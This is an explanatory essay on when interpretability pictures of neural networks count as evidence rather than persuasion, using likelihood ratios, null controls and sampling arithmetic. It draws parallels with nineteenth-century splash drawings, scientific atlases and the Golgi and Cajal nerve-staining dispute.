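# When Interpretability Images Count as Evidence Rather Than Persuasion

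## What interpretability images are and when a picture is evidence

An interpretability image is a visual display that researchers present as showing what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognizers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are right, and nobody writes out the rules it follows. As a result, developers can look up every number but explain little about how the network works. Interpretability research tries to explain more, and its papers are full of images such as heat maps on top of photographs, strange synthetic textures, text snippets with some words in color, and diagrams of boxes and arrows.

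These pictures help people think about networks, but problems arise when a picture also has to support a claim. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) granted that good visual displays are critical for understanding, but thought the "seductive allure" of visualization was holding the field back. They wrote that researchers looked over a few cases by eye without counting, and often never stated a hypothesis that an observation could have refuted. Leavitt and Morcos added that looking by eye also invites cherry-picking, even by researchers who don't intend it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same complaint and finds that even newer methods, which experiment on the network directly, often don't produce a testable claim.

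### Neurons, features and interventions

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers into another list for the next layer. A neuron is the unit that produces one number in such a list. In the simplest case, it multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The number it outputs is its activation. When an image model processes a photograph of a cat, every neuron has some activation, and researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high.

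In work on language models, "neuron" has a narrower meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use it only for the units in the middle of the MLP, a block in each layer of the model. On the input side, certain words make a neuron fire. On the output side, the neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

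Some neurons seem to stand for only one thing. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* calls a neuron monosemantic if a single feature of the input determines whether it activates strongly, and polysemantic if several unrelated features can do so. Its example of a polysemantic neuron fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers observe polysemanticity. Superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes from polysemanticity, is a theory that might explain it. According to this theory, the network has more concepts to store than neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

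Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on how one counts its jobs. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay of October 2026, treats this as one job with offshoots, but someone else could reasonably count three. Tigges and colleagues concede the general point that the label can depend on what one takes a single concept to be.

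A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as standing for one concept, so calling a pattern a feature already involves a human judgment about what it stands for. A feature may involve many neurons, since the concepts a network computes with need not line up with single neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Researchers usually picture features as directions, which may overlap, in a space with one axis per neuron. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, a sparse autoencoder (a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations) is meant to separate these overlapping directions so that each gets its own unit.

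An intervention is a change researchers make to part of a model to see whether its behavior changes as the image implies. Most often, they set a neuron's activation to zero and run the same inputs again. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, by switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks they studied on each pass, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. So a picture of what a neuron does at low activation may show something real that makes little difference to the output. But a component can matter even if switching it off changes nothing, because another pathway can do the same work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes such cases in its collection of known failures of interpretability methods.

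### Four kinds of picture

A saliency map is a heat map that highlights the pixels or words in an input that mattered most to the output. Their importance is usually judged by how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. If an image model answers "dog" and the map is brightest over the dog's head, a viewer naturally concludes that the model recognized the dog by its head.

A synthetic image, which many papers call a feature visualization, starts as random noise. A program then alters the pixels step by step to maximize a chosen neuron's activation, producing a picture full of repeated eyes, fur or wheels. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns against taking such pictures at face value, because someone could build a circuit into the network that makes the images misleading.

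To make a page of top examples, researchers run a large collection of photographs or texts through the model and display the inputs that most strongly activated one neuron or feature. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* compares this to measuring a nerve cell's tuning curve, which shows how strongly the cell responds as the stimulus varies. The comparison is slightly generous, because a tuning curve also records weak responses, while the page shows only the strongest. The reader of the page no longer has to be a person. Shone and Dunlap had either an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons, partly from their top passages.

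An attribution graph shows a model's computation on one input. Its nodes are the active features or neurons, and its arrows show estimates of how much each node contributed to the next and ultimately to the output. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers prune it. Arora and colleagues trace circuits using neurons as the units, whereas much earlier work used sparse autoencoder features.

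For each kind of picture, someone has to pick an exemplar, a single example that stands for a whole class. The exemplar may be the photograph under the heat map, the neuron whose page goes into the paper, or the sentence whose computation the graph traces.

### The likelihood ratio

A picture is evidence for a claim to the extent that one would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

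LR = P(image | claim true) / P(image | claim false)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that an observation supports one hypothesis over an incompatible rival if and only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival. The ratio of the first probability to the second measures the strength of the support. A ratio above 1 favors the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Only the ratio matters, so an image that is a thousand times less likely than another under both hypotheses is equally strong evidence.

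By Bayes' theorem, the ratio is also the factor by which a reader's odds ought to change. A reader who gives a claim odds of 1 to 4 and then sees an image with a ratio of 8 should end up at 2 to 1. Suppose the ratio was really 1 and the reader ends up at 2 to 1 anyway. Then the picture has persuaded. Persuasion, in the sense the word has here, is a change of belief that the likelihood ratio does not justify. It does not require bad faith, and it does not require that the claim be false; one can persuade people of a truth with a worthless picture. (Whether pictures actually move readers in this way is an empirical matter, which psychologists have studied with brain scans.)

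The classical school of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Likelihoodists accept it, but only for hypotheses that fix definite probabilities for the data. That restriction is useful here. "90% of neurons are readable" fixes a probability that a reader can compute with, but "most neurons are readable" does not, because it covers both 51% and 99%.

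The numerator, the chance of getting the picture if the claim is true, is seldom a problem. If a neuron does detect dogs, its top examples will probably show dogs. The denominator, the chance of getting the same picture if the claim is false, is harder to estimate. It may be high because another claim also fits the picture (the neuron detects fur), or because the picture contains an artifact, a feature that comes from the imaging method rather than the object. Researchers can estimate the risk of artifacts with a null control, which applies the method to something that lacks the structure in question and checks whether the structure still appears.

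*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with random weights, so that it has learned nothing. The paper then colors every component of the model's activations that correlates with whether the review was favorable, at the customary threshold of p < 0.05. Some components pass the threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicts sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. The usual statistical correction for multiple comparisons should remove the colored cells. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those from a random network are harder to catch, and only a null control reveals the problem.

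### Twenty readable features

The denominator also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a research group has a bank of 10,000 features, and call a feature readable if a person can say briefly and correctly what it responds to. One camp thinks 2% of the bank is readable, and the other thinks 90% is. The group publishes a figure with twenty features, all clearly readable. Which camp's view the figure supports, if either, depends on how the group picked those twenty.

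The two percentages are not far from real ones. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes his conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The figures come from different models and measures, and Cammarata warns that the newer one depends on the thresholds chosen, but they can serve as round numbers for the arithmetic.

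If the group picked the twenty features by hand, the figure is almost no evidence for either claim over the other. The bank holds 9,000 readable features under the 90% claim and 200 under the 2% claim, and a group that wants twenty good ones can find them in either case. The probability of the figure is therefore about 1 under both claims, so the likelihood ratio is also about 1, however striking the features are.

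If the group instead drew the twenty at random, the probability that all twenty are readable is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, on the 90% claim, and 0.02^20, or about 10^-34, on the 2% claim. (This treats the draws as independent. Drawing without replacement shrinks the second number by a further factor of less than three.) A probability of 0.12 is fairly low, since with 90% readable one would expect eighteen out of twenty. But that doesn't support the 2% claim, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

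| How the features reached the page | Probability if 90% are readable | Probability if 2% are readable | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty picked by hand | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| One random draw, readable | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Twenty random draws, all readable | 0.12 | 10^-34 | about 10^33 |
| Twenty random draws, all accepted by very lenient readers | 0.82 | 0.13 | about 6 |

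A single readable feature drawn at random is thus better evidence about the bank than twenty hand-picked ones. Hand-picked features are still informative if the group reports how many it inspected to find them. Going through the bank in random order, the group would need to inspect about 22 features to find twenty readable ones if 90% of the bank is readable, and about 1,000 if only 2% is. Stating the number of features inspected in the caption would help the reader more than the figure itself.

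The last row of the table accounts for reader error. So far "readable" has meant that the reader's description is correct. In practice, a figure shows only that somebody found a description convincing, and people easily find themes in snippets. Suppose readers accept every feature that really is readable, but also accept 90% of those that are not. Then a random feature passes with probability 0.99 on the 90% claim and 0.902 on the 2% claim. Over twenty draws, the ratio falls from 10^33 to about 6. The 90% false acceptance rate is made up for this example and probably too high, but a null control can measure the actual rate. Reader agreement, which is how often people who judge the same image separately give the same answer, cannot replace a null control, because readers who share a tendency to see patterns will agree with one another even when they are wrong.

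Twenty successes in twenty draws do not show that every feature is readable, even if the sample is perfectly random and the readers are strict. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound for the same problem in small clinical trials, where none of n patients has had a side effect. The highest failure rate π compatible with the data at 95% confidence solves (1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 20 that is 13.9%, so up to about 1,390 of the 10,000 features could be unreadable, which is too many to rule out a hidden dangerous behavior. Pushing the bound below 1% would take 299 random draws without a failure. The twenty draws are very strong evidence against the 2% claim, but they hardly separate 90% from 97%, where the likelihood ratio is only about 4.5.

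### Existing, being typical, doing work

The hand-picked figure was no evidence about the share of features that are readable, but one genuine example is enough to refute the claim that no feature in the bank is readable. An image can therefore be excellent evidence for one claim and no evidence for another, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of claim: that a pattern exists, that it is typical, and that it has a causal role in the model.

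Cammarata describes a neuron that fires for text about the Titanic. A page of its top-activating passages is good enough evidence that the model has a neuron whose strongest activations are on text about the Titanic.

A figure can leave unclear which kind of typicality it is meant to show. The top passages may not be typical of the neuron's activity. Here, the weaker activations also include passages about voyages in general, steam engines and other technologies of the era. The neuron may not be typical of the model's neurons, which is the question the random draws address. The model may also not be typical of other models. Tigges and colleagues could switch off all but about 7.8% of the activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a 2.9% rise in error. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models, and the share of activations that had to stay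 on ranged from 21.5% to 37.9% within the Gemma 3 family alone.

The causal claim needs a different kind of evidence, because what makes a neuron fire may be a poor guide to what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the prompts look unrelated, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both times, because the tool is John the Ripper and the evangelist is John. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, and someone who saw only its top-activating passages could have labelled it polysemantic.

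*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, all of which a pattern of activation must meet to represent a property. Information requires that the pattern correlate with the property well enough that a small classifier could be trained to detect the property from it. Use requires that the model rely on this information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Misrepresentation requires that the pattern can be wrong. If researchers copy it from an input that has the property into one that lacks it, the model should become more likely to mistake the second input for the first kind. For example, copying the Titanic neuron's activation into a passage about gardening should make the model more likely to treat the passage as being about the ship.

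A page of top examples is evidence about only one item in that list, Information. This limit is easy to overlook because the examples are often accurate about what they show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies the error as a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim. For example, they may show that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, then report that the network computes with it. Adding an intervention helps only if it could have failed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* holds that a causal claim needs a stable unit to intervene on, effects that researchers can predict, and clear criteria for success and failure.

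### What it is for an explanation to fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that behavioral faithfulness, meaning that an explanation correctly predicts a network's outputs, is too weak a test of whether the explanation is correct. Suppose a network tells whether a whole number is divisible by nine. One explanation is that it divides by nine and checks the remainder. Another is that it adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by nine. Both explanations predict the right output for every number, so outputs alone can't distinguish them. But they predict different intermediate values. For 738, the network should compute 18 if it adds the digits, or 82 with no remainder if it divides.

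Explanatory faithfulness is the stricter condition that the intermediate steps match too. In their definition, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over some range of data D to the extent that, for inputs from D, the intermediate activations s_i that E gives for each layer i closely match the model's own activations x_i. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and it holds only over a stated range of data, so a graph of the computation for one sentence may not be faithful for the next. The definition also applies only to explanations that yield intermediate values, which a heat map or a page of snippets does not. To test such a picture, somebody has to turn it into a description definite enough to predict activations, and the test then applies to the description.

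The definition assumes that the network contains something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealized account of the model's behavior in terms of its own learned structure, and hold that it is unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that for common interpretability questions the recorded activations do not single out one explanation, and it cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior. The two positions may be compatible, since the first concerns what is in the network and the second concerns what researchers can recover. The problem of recovery matters more to someone looking at a published diagram, because if ten different diagrams would have passed the same tests, passing them is weak evidence for the published one over the other nine.

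Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that an explanation always depends partly on the person giving it. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time, and the resulting pictures show the network as it looks under those assumptions. How closely an explanation must match the network depends on what the explanation is for. A rough description from a page of top examples may be enough for someone who wants to monitor or steer a model, but someone who has to guarantee its behavior in a safety-critical setting would need a far closer match.

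## Splash photographs and the choice of a typical specimen

Scientists chose typical examples long before neural networks existed, and the British physicist Arthur Worthington left an unusually candid account of how he chose his. In the 1870s he began drawing the splash a drop of liquid makes when it lands. For nearly two decades the splashes he published were symmetrical, with rays spaced evenly around a circle. In 1894 he managed to photograph some splashes, and they were irregular. When he looked back through his old drawings, he found many irregular splashes that he had left out of his published work.

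### Drawing by the light of a spark

A splash looks like a blur to the naked eye because each stage is still fading from view when the next arrives. In *The Splash of a Drop*, an 1894 lecture, Worthington described how he isolated a single stage. He sat in dim light with a drop on a smoked watch-glass at the end of one lever and an ivory ball at the end of another. An electromagnet released both together. The ball hit a plate and broke a circuit, which set off a bright spark beside the splash. The image stayed on his eye long enough for him to draw it. If the ball fell one foot, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch delayed the spark by about 0.0026 seconds, so he could see successive stages by using a new drop each time.

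One series of 30 drawings follows a drop of mercury, 0.15 inches wide, for about a twentieth of a second after it hits a glass plate. The drop flattens and shoots out about 24 rays, which merge in pairs into 12 lobes. The liquid then draws back together and rises in the middle. Worthington saw each drop for only an instant, so the series combines drawings of many drops as if they were a single splash.

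Some drops stuck slightly to the watch-glass, which made them wobble and land flattened or stretched, and the timing of the spark also varied a little. Worthington therefore made many drawings of each stage and picked out ones that formed a consecutive series. He told his audience that this took judgment, that as "a fallible human historian" he could judge wrongly, and that nobody could put such drawings in order without some theory of how the liquid moves.

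### Why he left the irregular drawings out

By 1894 photographic plates were sensitive enough to record a splash lit by a spark lasting less than about ten millionths of a second. In one series Worthington let mercury drops fall straight onto the plate, which recorded their outlines. He could match five of these photographs to his drawings, although in the last the irregularity almost hid the resemblance.

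Worthington thought he had been bound to reject the irregular drawings, "if only because identical irregularities never recur". He wanted to describe how drops splash in general, and a ray missing from a single splash seems to have no place in that description. He said the observer's mind fills up with an ideal splash, which he called the "Auto-Splash" and which may never happen.

Worthington had another reason, from physics, to expect symmetry. Surface tension makes a thread of liquid break up into evenly spaced drops, and he showed his audience that a ring of liquid does the same. He filled a circular groove with mercury and released it all at once, and the ring split into a circle of nearly equal drops. A splash throws up a rim of this kind, so the theory predicted evenly spaced rays, and he could attribute the exceptions to known disturbances, such as the sticky watch-glass.

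This is a respectable argument. An experimenter who throws out a reading because somebody bumped the table reasons the same way. But Worthington seems to have rejected drawings because of how the splash looked, without separate evidence that anything had gone wrong with the drop. He would have rejected drawings of drops that landed badly along with drawings of drops that landed well but splashed unevenly. The symmetry of the published drawings was therefore no evidence that splashes are symmetrical, just as twenty hand-picked features are no evidence about the rest of the bank. The drawings were still good evidence that the rim breaks up into rays and lobes, which the irregular photographs also show.

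He did leave in one kind of variation. The number of ribs and arms differed from drop to drop in a way that puzzled him, and he did not try to select drawings that agreed. The photographs later suggested that the count depends on when the splash is observed, because it throws up one set of arms after another, on varying scales, as the drop sinks into the liquid. He called this one of the few new points that the photographs had revealed. Because he had printed the puzzling counts, his readers could see that there was something to explain, which they could not do with the missing rays.

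Selection was only part of the trouble. Worthington projected one of his irregular photographs on a screen for an instant and found that most people reported a regular, symmetrical star. They were surprised when they examined the same picture in steady light. He believed that an observer can attend to only some of the rays, instinctively picks a stretch where they are evenly spaced, and fills in the rest from imagination. If a ray is missing, the observer assumes that he saw it badly. In several cases Worthington had watched a splash while the camera recorded it and had noted "quite regular", and the photograph then showed that it was not. (He granted that the darkness needed for photography made it harder to see well.)

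So even if he had published every drawing, the collection would probably have looked too regular. Anyone with access to his papers could have corrected for his selection by looking at the rejected sheets, but not for the irregularities he had failed to see. It took a different instrument to show that those existed.

### The perfected skeleton

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use this case to represent a much larger change. In *Objektivität* (2007), the German edition of their book *Objectivity*, they describe the photographs as a shock, after which Worthington came to see his search for the ideal splash as a defect of perception. Worthington's tone in the lecture is calmer. He called the discrepancy "curious and interesting" and said that the photographs bore out the drawings in many details. He had learned to distrust his eye, but he did not withdraw his old drawings,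 and printed nine series of them ahead of five series of photographs.

Daston and Galison's wider subject is the scientific atlas, a book of pictures that shows people in a field what the objects they study look like, such as livers, skulls, clouds or the tracks of particles. Natural objects vary too much for a science to work with directly, so an atlas supplies standard ones, and its makers have to choose which specimens to include. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces how atlas makers justified these choices from the eighteenth century on. In later work, Daston and Galison distinguish three ideals.

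They call the oldest "truth to nature." It aimed to show the form behind the individuals, and their main example is the figure of a human skeleton that Bernhard Albinus, an anatomist in Leiden, published in 1747. To make the figure accurate, Albinus cleaned and reassembled a real skeleton and checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He set up two grids of cords, one 4 feet from the skeleton and one 40, and had his artist copy what he saw square by square. But he had also chosen the skeleton for its proportions, and where it still fell short he "mended" it in the figure, as a painter leaves a blemish out of a handsome face.

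Under this ideal, the learned anatomist picks the exemplar and directs the artist. This guards against mistaking an accident, such as a cracked rib, for a property of the class, but it does so by letting the anatomist's taste and assumptions shape the picture. Albinus wanted bones that were pleasing to the eye, and he assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. A reader who doubts a detail has no specimen to check it against, because the skeleton in the picture never existed. In *Epistemic Virtues*, a talk on how scientists guard against error, Galison (2019) says the ideal broke down in the nineteenth century, when many more scientists were publishing ideal hearts and skulls and the ideals began to conflict.

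### Leaving the torn edges in

The response was mechanical objectivity, the ideal of letting an instrument make the image with as little human choice as possible. It took hold around the middle of the nineteenth century and did not depend on photography. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, describes the German physiologist Otto Funke, who drew crystals of blood and other body fluids as they appeared under his microscope. Funke knew that the yellow at the edge of the field came from a bad lens, but he painted it anyway, which would have seemed absurd to Albinus.

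Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased tissue in 1927, advised colleagues to leave the pictures to technicians so that their own beliefs could not influence the images. He printed tissue sections with frayed edges to show the limits of his technique. He allowed retouching only for dust particles and crack lines, but applying that exception still required someone to judge what counted as dust.

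In principle, the procedure determines the exemplar here, rather than anyone's choice. The ideal guards against the maker's theories and hopes, but it lets in artifacts, such as Funke's yellow edge, and every accident of the individual specimen. It can also lead people to trust a picture more than they should. Around 1900, American doctors worried about X-ray photographs in malpractice suits because a careless or dishonest operator could exaggerate a deformity by how he placed the plate, while judges and juries tended to assume that a photograph shows only what is there.

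### The trained eye

During the twentieth century some scientists decided that strict copying hid too much. Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, two radiologists who made an X-ray atlas of the skull in the 1960s, held that a picture could be unrealistic because it was natural. If it reproduced everything just as it appeared, a critical lesion could vanish into its surroundings, so they used their judgment to make the lesion visible. They wanted readers to be able to recognize a tumor in a particular patient's skull, which Galison stresses was different from Albinus's goal of showing the perfect form.

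Trained judgment is the ideal of relying on experts' practiced eye to pick out and interpret what matters in an image. The experts need training but not genius. Atlases of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, promised that a few weeks' training would enable people to tell different kinds of seizure apart. One such atlas, published in 1941, was meant to help readers see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find. It called a "seeing eye" the most valuable instrument an electroencephalographer could have, though it also recommended measurements wherever possible.

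Having an expert edit the picture guards against artifacts and keeps accurate but unimportant detail from obscuring what matters, but it also allows errors that experts share. If an expert removes something real because it looks like an artifact, the finished picture contains no sign of it, and colleagues who learned from the same atlas are likely to approve. The 1941 atlas defended judging recordings at a glance by analogy, claiming that people can tell members of two ethnic groups apart by sight, often better than by measuring their bodies. The analogy doesn't establish how often a trained reader is right about a brain recording. Finding that out requires measuring readers' accuracy, as radiologists later did with X-rays.

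### Which photograph to print

Worthington still had to choose exemplars when he photographed splashes instead of drawing them. In *A Study of Splashes*, Worthington (1908) explains that each photograph, like each of his drawings, shows a different drop, so a page of nine numbered photographs that appears to follow one splash is a composite of nine. The method assumes that a splash repeats exactly whenever a drop lands under exactly the same conditions. But he reports that the conditions were never exactly the same, because every drop stuck to its cup a little and wobbled as it fell.

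Worthington also had to choose which of the camera's pictures people would see. He says he picked photographs for the Royal Society solely to clarify technical points, which meant sacrificing some beauty. In the book, he hoped general readers would admire the beauty of the forms.

To test his timing, he photographed a falling ball against a scale four times at the same setting and printed all four results. In three, the ball was within about a millimeter of the same place. In the fourth, it was 4.5 millimeters too high, which meant that the spark had come about 1/600 of a second early. The spark's image in that picture was also larger and brighter, which pointed to the cause. By printing the bad result with the good ones, he let readers estimate how far to trust the times he gave for the splashes, but he did not give them a comparable count of regular and irregular splashes.

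Atlas makers tried many rules for choosing what to show, and Galison lists several in his 2019 talk. The rules differ in what a reader cannot tell from the printed page.

| Rule | Example | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best specimen and improve it | Albinus's skeleton, 1747 | How far real bodies depart from it |
| Portray one individual | The anatomist William Hunter's pictures of the pregnant womb, 1774 | Which details are peculiar to that woman |
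| Take the first one discovered | Type specimens, which define species in zoology and botany | Whether most of the species looks like it |
| Give an average | Mean weights of organs, such as livers | How widely organs vary, unless the atlas adds it |
| Superimpose many pictures | Francis Galton's composite portraits of criminals, 1878 | What any one of them looked like |
| Show the limits of the normal | Rudolf Grashey's X-ray atlas, from 1905 | How common each variant is |

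Galton thought that his composites would remove the artist's imagination entirely. He exposed one photographic plate to a series of portraits, so that shared features would reinforce one another and individual ones would fade. This made the blending mechanical, but a person had still chosen which portraits to include.

Grashey, a German radiologist, went furthest towards admitting that one picture cannot stand for a class. He was committed to printing X-rays of individuals without artistic help, which left him with a problem that Albinus never had. If every skull differs from every other, a doctor cannot easily tell whether an odd shadow is a disease or just an odd skull. Grashey therefore collected the most striking rare forms that were still healthy and displayed them prominently to mark the limits of the normal. He compared them to wanted posters. He also recognized that X-rays distort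 what they show, since they flatten a solid body and change when the tube moves, and that one could learn the distortions by X-raying a skeleton with metal tags on its parts. This closely resembles the null control, because it tests the imaging method on an object whose structure is already known.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis made a similar proposal in the discussion after Galison's talk. He said that in automatic classification, the cases that only just belong to a group represent it better than its central member, real or imaginary. He wasn't sure anyone had ever made an atlas that way, but Grashey's comes close.

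Galison points out that collecting a range of examples could go on forever, since even the skulls of the people in one room vary a good deal. A range also shows which forms are possible without showing which are usual. If a common form and a very rare one each get a plate, a reader may think they are equally frequent. A random sample would show how common each form is, but none of the rules in the table produces one. The type specimen comes closest because nobody picks it for its looks, but the first animal a collector happens to find may be unusual.

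### How far the three ideals overlap

The later ideals did not fully replace the oldest of the three. An admiring review of *Objectivity* in American Scientist (2008) noted that a field guide to birds still shows a composite, because that is more helpful for identifying a species than a portrait of one bird. The review's other reservation was that images are only one route to objectivity, and historians have shown that statistical analysis was just as important. This omission matters a good deal for the choice of exemplars, because sampling is the obvious way to find out what is typical without relying on anyone's visual judgment.

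Daston and Galison's own cases also don't fit neatly into the periods they describe. Hunter insisted on portraying the individual object exactly as he saw it, decades before photography. Galton used photographs to look for ideal types. As late as 1906, Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who shared a Nobel Prize for their work on the nervous system, were still drawing nerve cells according to opposed ideals. The brain-wave atlases are also hard to classify. In 1992 Daston and Galison discussed the 1941 atlas together with Grashey's, as the work of people who distrusted their own judgment and left the judging to the reader. Galison later described such atlases as a model of trained judgment.

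This is consistent with Daston and Galison's account. In the preface to *Objektivität* they write that the history shows fewer breaks than new alignments, and the book has a section on truth to nature after the arrival of objectivity. Galison has called his dates for the first period, 1730 to 1830, arbitrary and overly precise. On this reading, a new ideal joins the older ones and changes what scientists feel they have to justify. In 1894, for example, Worthington explained a selection he had made without comment years earlier.

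That position is easier to defend than a strict sequence, but it supports fewer predictions. If it is right, a picture's date is a poor guide to how its maker chose it, and we have to examine each step separately. In a current atlas of neurons, for instance, software may rank the examples, a researcher may choose which neurons to display, and a practiced reader may write the labels.

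## Stained nerve cells and the bacterial mesosome

Albinus could compare his figure with the bone itself, but nobody can check a picture of a nerve cell or the inside of a bacterium that way. Both are too small and transparent to show much until somebody hardens, stains, slices or freezes them, and any of these treatments can add something to the picture or leave something out. This problem was central to two long disputes. Anatomists argued for decades over whether nerve cells join into a continuous network, and microbiologists spent about twenty years studying a structure in bacterial cells that their own chemicals had produced.

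### The black reaction

In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi published a new way to stain brain tissue. He hardened pieces of brain in potassium dichromate and then soaked them in silver nitrate. The two chemicals form a dark precipitate that fills a cell out to its thinnest branches and leaves the surroundings a clear yellow. Only a small share of the cells fill, usually estimated at 1% to 5%, and nobody has fully explained why those cells fill when their neighbors don't.

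The stain was useful because it colored so few cells. Grey matter is so densely packed that staining every cell would turn a slice solid black, but an anatomist can follow a single black cell across a clear background. The chemistry, rather than the anatomist, determines which cells are stained. This resembles mechanical objectivity, but a type of cell that never took up the silver would be missing from every slide.

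Golgi believed he was looking at a network. He accepted that dendrites, the short branches of a nerve cell, end freely, and he thought they fed the cell. He had also discovered that axons, the long fibers that carry signals away from the cell, give off side branches. In his slides these branches ran into a tangle in which he could find no ends. He took the tangle to be one continuous structure through which large parts of the brain acted together.

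Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist, first saw the stain in Madrid in 1887 and soon changed the preparation. He put the tissue through the chemicals twice, which filled the cells more reliably, and cut thicker slices so that more fibers lay whole within a slice. He also switched to embryos and very young animals. Mature axons often have a fatty sheath, myelin, which keeps the silver out, so the black line may stop where the sheath begins. In embryos the fibers are shorter and don't yet have the sheath. In 1888 Cajal reported that certain axons in the cerebellum of birds end in little baskets around the bodies of other cells, touching them without joining.

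Cajal's slides were better than Golgi's, but they could not settle whether nerve cells were separate or fused. A black fiber that stops beside a cell looks the same whether the fiber ends there or the silver failed to cross a bridge between them. A tangle looks continuous whether its fibers fuse or only cross at different depths in a thick slice. So each man could explain away the other's pictures. Using embryos raised the likelihood ratio of a free ending, because it removed one known cause of false endings. But neither man could have seen the gap at a typical synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, because it is about 20 nanometers wide and a light microscope cannot separate points much closer than 200.

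### Evidence that did not depend on silver

Some of the best arguments for separate nerve cells came from people who did not use Golgi's stain. In the 1880s the embryologist Wilhelm His traced developing nerve fibers and found that each one grows out of a single cell, and that its tip is unattached for a time. The psychiatrist Auguste Forel argued that when a fiber is cut, its cell may waste away, but the damage tends to stop at that cell's limits instead of spreading as it might in a continuous network. Wilhelm Waldeyer reviewed such results in 1891 and named the separate cells "neurons".

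Cajal himself used a second stain to settle a smaller question. He had drawn dendrites covered in tiny spines, which some colleagues took for needles of precipitated silver. In 1896 he reported that the spines also appeared with methylene blue, which colors nerve cells by a different chemistry and leaves no silver behind, so silver could not explain the spines on those slides. Philosophers use the term robustness for this kind of argument, in which agreement between independent methods makes a result more credible.

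When Golgi and Cajal accepted their shared Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi used his lecture to attack the neuron doctrine, the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and Cajal defended it the next day. Golgi had some support from work with other stains, in which Stephan von Apáthy and Albrecht Bethe had reported fine threads that seemed to run from one nerve cell into the next. Both camps could therefore claim that different methods agreed with them, at least if they did not look too closely at what each method could resolve.

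The next year Ross Harrison, an American biologist, put a scrap of embryonic frog tissue in a drop of lymph and watched nerve fibers grow out of it into empty fluid. The tissue was alive and unstained. The experiment showed that a fiber does not need an existing bridge to grow along, but not what happens when the fiber reaches another cell.

Electron microscopes finally resolved the contact between nerve cells in the 1950s. George Palade and Sanford Palay, and separately Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett, found two membranes at the synapse with a narrow gap between them. They had treated the tissue with osmium tetroxide, a harsh chemical that reacts with fatty membranes and makes them visible. Evidence that didn't rely on osmium also pointed to separate cells, including the nerve endings Cajal stained with silver, Forel's injury experiments and Harrison's observations of growing fibers.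 This made it less likely that the osmium had opened the gap.

Later findings partly supported Golgi. In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter described a junction in the crayfish where current passes directly from one nerve cell to another. At such electrical junctions the membranes lie only a few nanometers apart, and channels through both let ions and small molecules cross. The cells keep their own membranes, so the neuron doctrine still holds anatomically, but their contents are not fully separate. Mammals also have these junctions, for example in the retina. The squid's giant axon is a stronger exception to the doctrine, because it forms when the axons of many cells fuse.

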